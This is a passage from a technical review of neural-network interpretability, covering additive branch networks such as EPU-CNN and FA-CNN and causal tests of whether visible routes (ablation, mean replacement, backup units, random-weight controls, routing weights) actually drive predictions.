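| Light–dark only | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Both colour branches | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Both greyscale branches | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Colour matters most in endoscopy, where the two colour branches do better without the others. This agrees with medical research on finding abnormalities in the gut. But the paper doesn't say whether the researchers retrained the network for each combination. If they did, the table measures how much information each input contains rather than how much the full network relied on each branch.

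EPU-CNN also produces a map of relevant regions for each branch. It averages the half of a middle layer's feature maps with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied their values are. Dimas and colleagues tested the maps by replacing either the least or the most relevant pixels and comparing the network's confidence in the two cases. The maps did better than Grad-CAM maps from the same layer on all seven groups of images. Unlike the contributions, the relevance maps are not part of the sum, and a feature map can have high entropy without affecting its branch's output.

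Gatoula, Dimas and Iakovidis (2025), in *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility*, used the contributions to select computer-generated medical images for training. They averaged each of the four contributions over real images, then selected generated images with similar proportions between the four. Training on these images usually gave better classifiers than training on a random selection. For one set of endoscopic images, the AUC rose from 71.6% to 79.0%, although for one set of retinal images it fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The contributions therefore contain useful information, but the method would work equally well if the branches had no names.

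### Class scores as sums over the image

A class score can also be a sum over positions in the image. In FA-CNN, described in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026), each class has its own maps in the last layer, and its score is the average of those maps over all positions. The reserved maps resemble those of CSG and PICNN, but the assignment is fixed and every class gets the same number of maps, 20 on CIFAR-10 and six on datasets with 100 classes.

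Suppose each class has one map with four positions, and the class score is the average of the map's values. A "cat" map containing 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0 gives a score of 0.3, and a "car" map containing 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a score of 0.1. The network divides each score by their total, which gives 75% for "cat" and 25% for "car". The first position in the "cat" map supplies two thirds of the cat score.

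Farvardin and Chapman also wanted the maps in earlier layers to be readable. An ordinary convolutional layer can combine its input channels in any order, so a pattern in channel 5 may reappear in channel 90 of the next layer. FA-CNN instead makes each channel continue the channel with the same number in the layer before:

$$X_L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big)$$

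Here $X_L$ holds the maps of layer $L$ and $F$ is the layer's computation. The tanh keeps each new term between −1 and 1. If a value in layer 9 is 0.6, layer 10 keeps 90% of it and adds or subtracts at most 0.1, so the result lies between 0.44 and 0.64. Apart from the effects of the rectifier and pooling, each map is a running average of what the layers have added so far. The channels keep the same order from layer to layer. Convolution itself links the maps to image positions, and this link becomes coarser each time the network shrinks its maps.

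This design gives up the learned weights of an ordinary classifier and the freedom to rearrange channels. The table shows accuracy (in %). The first four networks were trained in the same simple way, without momentum or weight decay. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | 93.13 | 77.03 | 81.78 |
| FA-CNN with an ordinary classifier | 93.80 | 75.32 | 77.50 |
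| Same layers without either change | 92.97 | 75.07 | 76.98 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.57 | 73.96 | 77.74 |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.89 | 77.31 | 83.44 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 94.49 | 78.10 | 82.96 |

FA-CNN is 1.1 to 1.8 points less accurate than the best ResNet. The fairest comparison is with a network that has the same layers but neither change, and FA-CNN is more accurate than that network on all three datasets. Most of the gain on the two larger datasets comes from the reserved maps. This is surprising because CSG and PICNN lost accuracy on datasets with many classes, and repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

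### Testing the class maps

Farvardin and Chapman prove that in FA-CNN, the average of a class's last maps is identical to its Grad-CAM heat map. Grad-CAM weights each map by the slope of the class score, and in FA-CNN this slope is the same for all the maps of the class and zero for all other maps. The design therefore guarantees the perfect correlation they report between the average and the heat map, so this result does not test the design.

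The test on ImageNet-100 removed a growing share of pixels from the images and measured accuracy. It probably removed the least relevant pixels first. The paper's method section describes removing the most relevant ones, but its results treat high accuracy as success and its conclusion mentions irrelevant pixels. All the methods beat random removal. With up to 20% of the pixels removed, FA-CNN's maps did worse than RISE and K-Occlusion, two slow methods that hide parts of the image and rerun the network. With 40% to 60% removed, they did about as well as both.

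The two slower methods raised accuracy at first. Farvardin and Chapman suggest that this is because these methods can identify evidence against a class, such as a trash can next to a shipping crate. FA-CNN's maps contain no negative values, so they cannot mark such regions.

The maps from earlier layers have weaker support. On a photograph of a stork, they highlighted grass until about layer 9 and from layer 12 onward resembled the Grad-CAM maps. The proof of gradual change applies to maps rescaled by depth and allows each of the 24 layers to change a value by up to 1/24 of the full range, so a value can change by up to half the range between layers 12 and 24.

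### Limits of an exact sum

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes the main advantage of additive models over methods such as SHAP, which divide up a prediction after it is made. An additive model's explanation is exact because the contributions it shows are the ones it adds up to make the prediction. In an EPU-CNN, this exactness applies only to the last step, where the branch outputs are combined, because each branch is an ordinary convolutional network with entangled filters.

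Adding the branches' contributions also restricts what the network can learn. Suppose a fruit is ripe if it is red and smooth or green and rough, and unripe if it is red and rough or green and smooth. A colour branch and a texture branch cannot represent this rule, because the totals for the two ripe fruits would both have to be positive and those for the two unripe fruits both negative. This is impossible because each pair's totals add up to the same number, the contributions of red, green, smooth and rough plus twice the constant.

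Gatoula and colleagues argue that EPU-CNN can handle interactions between features, because each branch learns complex patterns and joint training makes the branches complementary. But neither property makes the colour branch's output depend on the texture branch's input. In practice, roughness may be visible in the colour map, since the map is still an image. The colour branch could then learn the rule alone, which would improve accuracy but make "colour" a less fitting name for the branch. Similarly, a blue–yellow branch could recognise a banana by its outline.

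*Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) restricts its inputs more strictly. Its colour network receives scrambled images, which keep the colours but lose the outlines. Two further layers combine the shape, texture and colour outputs, so the features can interact, but their contributions are estimates based on gradients. *Neural Additive Experts* is a compromise that gives each feature several functions and combines them according to context. A feature's contribution can then vary with the other features, but only between the lowest and highest outputs of its functions.

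Even when the branches' contributions add up exactly to the network's score, the split between them may be arbitrary. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out that adding a constant to one term and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. This matters for EPU-CNN because some of its branches leaned towards one class whatever the image showed, as the light–dark and coarse–fine branches did on endoscopic images. A bar chart for a single image would show that constant lean as if it were evidence about the image. Dimas and colleagues left the two branches out of their endoscopic charts, but if the network still contained them, the remaining bars no longer added up to its score. Subtracting each branch's average would be a better solution.

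Related inputs cause a harder problem. If two branches detect the same outline, contributions of 0.4 and 0.4 give the same answer as 0.8 and 0. Zhang, Martinelli and John generated data in which the outcome depended on three variables, then replaced one variable with another that closely predicted it. The prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs, although part of the outcome was now attributed to a different variable. EPU-CNN's four inputs separate colour from brightness and broad shapes from fine detail, but a banana's outline can appear in all of them. Dimas and colleagues did not report whether a branch's contributions stay the same when training is repeated. Zhang, Martinelli and John recommend giving experts several equally accurate models to compare, which would show how much the contributions shift between branches.

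## Tests of whether a visible route causes the prediction

The branch outputs of an EPU-CNN are exact contributions to its score. Most routes lie further from the answer, and a display of gates, routing weights or tree nodes is then only a hypothesis about what caused the prediction. Even a single soft gate can mislead. Suppose the last layer of a network has these values for a photograph of a cat:

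| Filter | Gate | Average of its map | Weight for "cat" | Added to the cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Fur | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A chart of the gates would present fur as the main route, although the ears filter adds more than seven times as much. Earlier layers offer no such simple product to check, so researchers have to change the route and see what happens to the answer. Covering a wheel or a face in the image is not enough, because that changes the filters' input as well as the route. These are the main tests:

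| Test | What researchers do | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Set the route's outputs to zero | The route matters because it is active or has large gates |
| Replacement | Give the route its outputs for another image, or its average outputs | The route carries information about this image, when the network only reacted badly to zeros |
| Keeping only the route | Switch off everything else | The units that matter most are enough to produce the answer |
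| Random routes | Repeat the test with random sets of units of the same size | The route is special, when any set of that size would do |
| Random weights | Apply the whole method to an untrained network | The network learned the structure, when the architecture or the method produced it |

Testing a route by keeping only its units and setting the rest to zero has two known weaknesses. The pattern of zeros can reveal the class, as it can with reserved filters. Khakzar and colleagues also found that the route can include units that were inactive in the full network.

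### When zero is an unfamiliar value

Zeroing is the easiest way to remove a filter, but zero may be a value that the filter never produces. Suppose a brightness filter outputs about 5 for every photograph and adds this amount to the cat score, and the classifier subtracts a constant 5 to compensate. The other filters give 6 for "cat" and 5 for "car":

| Output of the brightness filter | Cat score | Car score | Answer |
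|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 (actual value) | 6.2 | 5 | cat |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | car |
| 5 (average over all images) | 6 | 5 | cat |
| 4.6 (from a photograph of a car) | 5.6 | 5 | cat |

The brightness filter's output is nearly the same for every image, so it can hardly distinguish cats from cars. Zeroing that output still changes the network's answer from "cat" to "car", because the output was never 0 during training. The change therefore doesn't show that the filter recognises cats.

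*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats its main tests with averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averages and values from other inputs remove the information that varies between inputs and keep what is constant. But an average can also be a value that the filter never outputs. If a filter outputs 0 for half the images and 6 for the rest, its average is 3. And if the replacement comes from an image of another cat, the ears filter will receive almost the same value as before, and the test will miss the filter's importance.

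Whether researchers replace switched-off connections with zeros or averages can decide the result, especially when they keep a small route and switch off everything else. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* switched off 71% to 95% of the connections in the larger language models. Those models' accuracy fell below 0.4% with zeros, while accuracy across all the models was between 14% and 68% with averages. A route can therefore fail a sufficiency test because researchers replaced the connections around it with zeros. The effect also depends on the task. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), zeros and averages gave similar results for one group of text-editing operations and different results for another.

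Zeros should often cause fewer problems in convolutional networks. A rectifier already sets the wheels filter's output to zero for many images without wheels, and training with hard gates produces zeros from every filter whose gate varies. Zeroing filters that are always on, like the brightness filter, is still a problem.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the two methods on convolutional networks. They looked for small sets of filters that gave nearly the same scores as the whole network while the other filters stayed fixed at zero or at their averages. They then used a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a range. It checked whether the scores stayed close when the other filters took any values that a small range of images could produce. These are the shares of filter sets that passed:

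| Dataset | Found with zeros | Found with averages |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Neither method was better on all three datasets, and many of the sets worked only for the values used to find them. When Hadad and colleagues used the verifier during the search, every set was guaranteed to pass and was about as large as before. But a search on CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and verifiers cannot yet handle the largest networks.

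Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than replacing values with averages. It swaps in values from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports pathways that do well on the averaging test but are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing.

### Two filters that do the same job

Removal can also make an important filter look useless. Suppose a network has two filters for pointed ears, A and B, which both output 3 for the cat photograph. The next layer passes on the larger of the two values, and the cat score is twice that value. Other filters give "car" a score of 5:

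| Filters left on | Larger ear value | Cat score | Car score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 6 | 5 | cat |
| All except A | 3 | 6 | 5 | cat |
| All except B | 3 | 6 | 5 | cat |
| All except A and B | 0 | 0 | 5 | car |
| Only A | 3 | 6 | 0 | cat |
| Only B | 3 | 6 | 0 | cat |

Suppose filters A and B both detect ears, and either is enough for the network to predict "cat". Removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so a researcher who tests one filter at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use ears. The network stops predicting "cat" when both are removed. Calling A the route would be arbitrary because B is also enough, so the explanation should include both filters as alternatives.

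Real networks have this kind of redundancy. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) found that dropping any single channel from a model of early visual cortex, built from banks of filters, barely affected performance. The best-documented case is in a language model, GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied it on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which move information between words, help the model answer "Mary". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one scored 2.57, and removing the three heads changed this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

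Testing every pair of filters would reveal such backups, but a layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead remove the known route and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining unit. In the example with two ear filters, removing A raises the effect of removing B from 0 to 6. In a transformer, their method separated the documented backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit until the main route is removed. The procedure would work equally well with filters.

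Cancellation causes the opposite mistake. Suppose filter C adds 6 to the cat score, D adds 5 and E subtracts 5, while the car score is 4. Removing D lowers the cat score from 6 to 1 and changes the answer, so D looks necessary. But removing both D and E leaves the score at 6. Hadad and colleagues give a logical example in which removing any single part of a circuit breaks it, yet removing a certain pair leaves it working. A route may therefore be larger than necessary even if every unit in it passes the necessity test.

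### Random routes of the same size

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison to the damage done by removing other units, so Mu and colleagues compared cutting ConceptFlow's pathways with cutting other connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns such comparisons into statistical tests. A route passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the network's behaviour better than a chosen share of random routes, say 90%. It passes the "partial necessity" test if removing it does more damage than removing a random route in a chosen share of cases.

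Comparison with a random selection of filters or neurons can strengthen a claim or undermine it. *Revealing Fine Structures of the Retinal Receptive Field by Deep Learning Networks* (2018) pruned a small convolutional model of a retinal cell. When the model instead kept randomly selected filters with the same number of weights, its performance dropped to zero over ten random trials. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) divided networks into clusters of neurons and compared the damage from removing true and random clusters. On its measure, a value above 1 meant that the true clusters mattered more, but some values were below 1, such as 0.93 and 0.98, so those clusters were no more important than random groups.

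Comparing a route with a random set of equal size may not be fair, because removing filters from different layers, or with different levels of activity, can do very different amounts of damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and how far their removal shifted the model's output. With these sets in place of the real one, the AUC for finding the backup heads fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, which shows that the backups belonged to that route. For a convolutional network, the random filters should at least come from the same layers as the route's filters and have similar average outputs.

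### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions, because they had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this story to argue that many methods for explaining networks also find structure where there is none. Its remedy is to run the complete method on copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ is the score of the explanation and there are $B$ random copies, the p-value is

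$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048 if none of them matches or beats the trained network.

In one experiment, researchers trained small classifiers to detect positive or negative opinions in film reviews from the internal outputs of the language model BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results for each layer were not statistically distinguishable from results for the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Presumably, much of the information was in the words themselves, and even random layers passed it on.

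Images are likely to cause the same problem, since even random filters produce similar outputs for similar photographs. Cowsik and colleagues saw this in their untrained network, whose paths grouped nearly identical patches. Pathway studies that present clusters of similar images as evidence therefore need an untrained network as a control. This control is less useful for removal tests, which look for a drop in accuracy, because an untrained classifier is already at chance. Milder controls keep part of what the network has learned, for example by randomising one block of layers or rotating the filter outputs, as in *Network Dissection*.

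### Routing weights in two language models

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* tests whether visible routing weights reveal what causes a prediction. It studies two language models with 0.6 billion parameters each. In an ordinary transformer, as in a residual network, every layer adds its output to a running total. Block Attention Residuals replaces this fixed sum with a weighted average of earlier stages, whose weights show how much each stage contributes. The stages are the input embedding (the words as vectors), the latest finished block of layers, older finished blocks, and the block in progress.

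One model learned its routing weights during training. The other was an ordinary model loaded into the same architecture afterwards, and its routing weights follow a fixed formula that does not depend on the text. With $S$ stages available, the block in progress receives a weight of $e^3/(S-1+e^3)$, which averages 0.84 over the depth of the network, and the other stages share the rest equally.

To remove a route, the study sets its weight to zero and rescales the others so that they still add up to 1. For example, removing the last of four routes with weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 changes the weights to 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Keeping the total weight constant disrupts the layer's input less than zeroing alone would.

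Both models answered 200 questions with four options each. A prompt listed two to four names, each paired with a word, and asked for the word that belonged to one of them. The fall in the logarithm of the right answer's probability is a finer measure than accuracy:

| Route removed | Accuracy, fixed weights | Fall in log-probability | Accuracy, trained weights | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
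| None | 56.0% | 0 | 54.0% | 0 |
| Input embedding | 55.5% | 0.00 | 23.5% | 7.25 |
| Latest finished block | 56.5% | 0.00 | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Older finished blocks | 55.5% | 0.02 | 47.0% | 1.80 |
| Block in progress | 30.5% | 8.24 | 32.5% | 4.18 |

The model with fixed weights needed only one route, the block in progress, and still scored 55.5% with that route alone. The trained model needed three routes. With only one kind of source, it scored at most 24%, about the level of guessing.

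The trained model's average weights did not match these effects. Each of its layers has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes each word separately:

| Route | Weight, attention | Effect of removal | Weight, feedforward | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older finished blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
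| Block in progress | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feedforward parts, the embedding had less than half the weight of the block in progress but five times its effect. In the attention parts, the mismatch between weight and effect was slight, since the two routes with the largest weights also had the two largest effects.

Some of the gap may arise because the weights are averaged over all layers, while nearly all of the embedding's effect occurs in the first third of the network. The earliest layers have only two stages to choose from, so the embedding's weight could be much higher there. Comparing weights and effects layer by layer would settle this. The study also covers only one artificial task and a single model of each kind. Its author notes that removing a route may have no effect even if the route carries information, because other routes can replace that information, as with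 the two ear filters.

The method also applies to convolutional networks with soft routing, where researchers could remove an expert from a mixture, or a connection between capsules, and rescale the remaining weights in the same way. The comparison with fixed weights applies too, because an ordinary convolutional network with added gates can display a route unrelated to the image. The particular routes do not apply, since a convolutional classifier has no word embeddings or attention between words. Hard gates have no weights to compare, so the equivalent mismatch would be between how often a gate opens and how much closing it affects the prediction.

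### Paths that reinforce and cancel one another

All these tests switch routes on or off, and when routes interact, the result depends on which others are on. The path scores of Liu and colleagues take this into account. With $\alpha$ running from 0 at the blank baseline to 1 at the actual image, the score, or contribution, of a path $p$ through the unit outputs $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_L$ is

$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

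Their smallest example is a network with inputs $a$ and $b$ and the output $a + b - ab$. Each input has a direct path to the output and a second path through a hidden unit $c$, which supplies the term $-ab$. The slope along $a \to c$ to the output is $-b$. When both inputs rise from 0 to 1, this slope goes from 0 to −1, so the path's contribution is the average, −0.5. For $a = b = 1$, the output is 1, and the tests give:

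| Path | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ through $c$ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $b$ through $c$ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Removal counts the interaction twice, and keeping one path at a time misses it completely. Only the contributions add up to the output.

Liu and colleagues compared the contributions of paths in their digit-reading network with the effects of removing them. They removed each of the 100 strongest paths through one neuron in 3,001 situations, with different sets of other neurons switched off. A path's contribution was close to the typical effect of removing it, but that effect often varied much more from one situation to another. Removing all of the neuron's positive paths at once also changed the score by about the sum of their contributions.

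Positive and negative effects often cancelled. Liu and colleagues divided the combined size of the positive and negative effects by the net effect. This ratio was about three times as large for complete paths as for single connections, with similar results in three networks trained from different starting weights. In the convolutional model of the retina, which predicts the responses of 36 cells, the combined size was typically 6.2 times the net effect, and negative paths accounted for 45% of it. For one cell, the negative paths became active briefly, just as the positive ones peaked, so they may sharpen its response. The model's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, which limits what can be learned from it about real retinas.

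Liu and colleagues also analysed pairs of attention heads in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The pairs formed recurring groups of positive and negative contributions, and a group's influence could change sign between images of the same class. The researchers don't claim that these groups have a meaning people could name.

The results are also evidence against building a route by choosing the strongest units layer by layer. In a digit network with three hidden layers, this kind of search had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as requested before it found all the strongest ones. Liu and colleagues' own search found the top 100,000 paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes, but it needs too much memory to be practical for very wide networks.

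### Whether people can predict the network's answer

A route can pass every causal test and still not help the person looking at it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two ways to check whether an explanation helps. In forward simulation, people see an input with an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict its output for an altered version of the input. For example, people shown a pathway through a wheel detector might predict whether the network would still output "car" with the wheels hidden.

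Studies of pathways have mostly asked people easier or different questions than whether the visible route causes the prediction. Wang and colleagues asked whether images with similar gates looked alike. Wan and colleagues came closer by asking people to spot misclassified images, but participants did only slightly better than chance.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) offers a suitable design. The study chose one main measure in advance, the share of 20 test cases in which a participant correctly predicted the AI's decision from the explanation. It hid the decision so that participants could not copy it, and used a task in which neither expert knowledge nor visual intuition would help. Both precautions matter for pathways because a path such as "animal, pet, cat" ends with the answer, and anyone can recognise a cat in a photograph without knowing what the network did. Another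 group of participants should see paths taken from other images, to check whether the correct path helps more than a wrong one.

People may struggle to predict even a simple model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch how the model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards, they predicted its output for new texts only slightly better than chance, and those who had seen explanations did no better than those who hadn't. This was true even for a linear model, which adds up a weighted contribution from each word, much as an EPU-CNN adds up the outputs of its branches.
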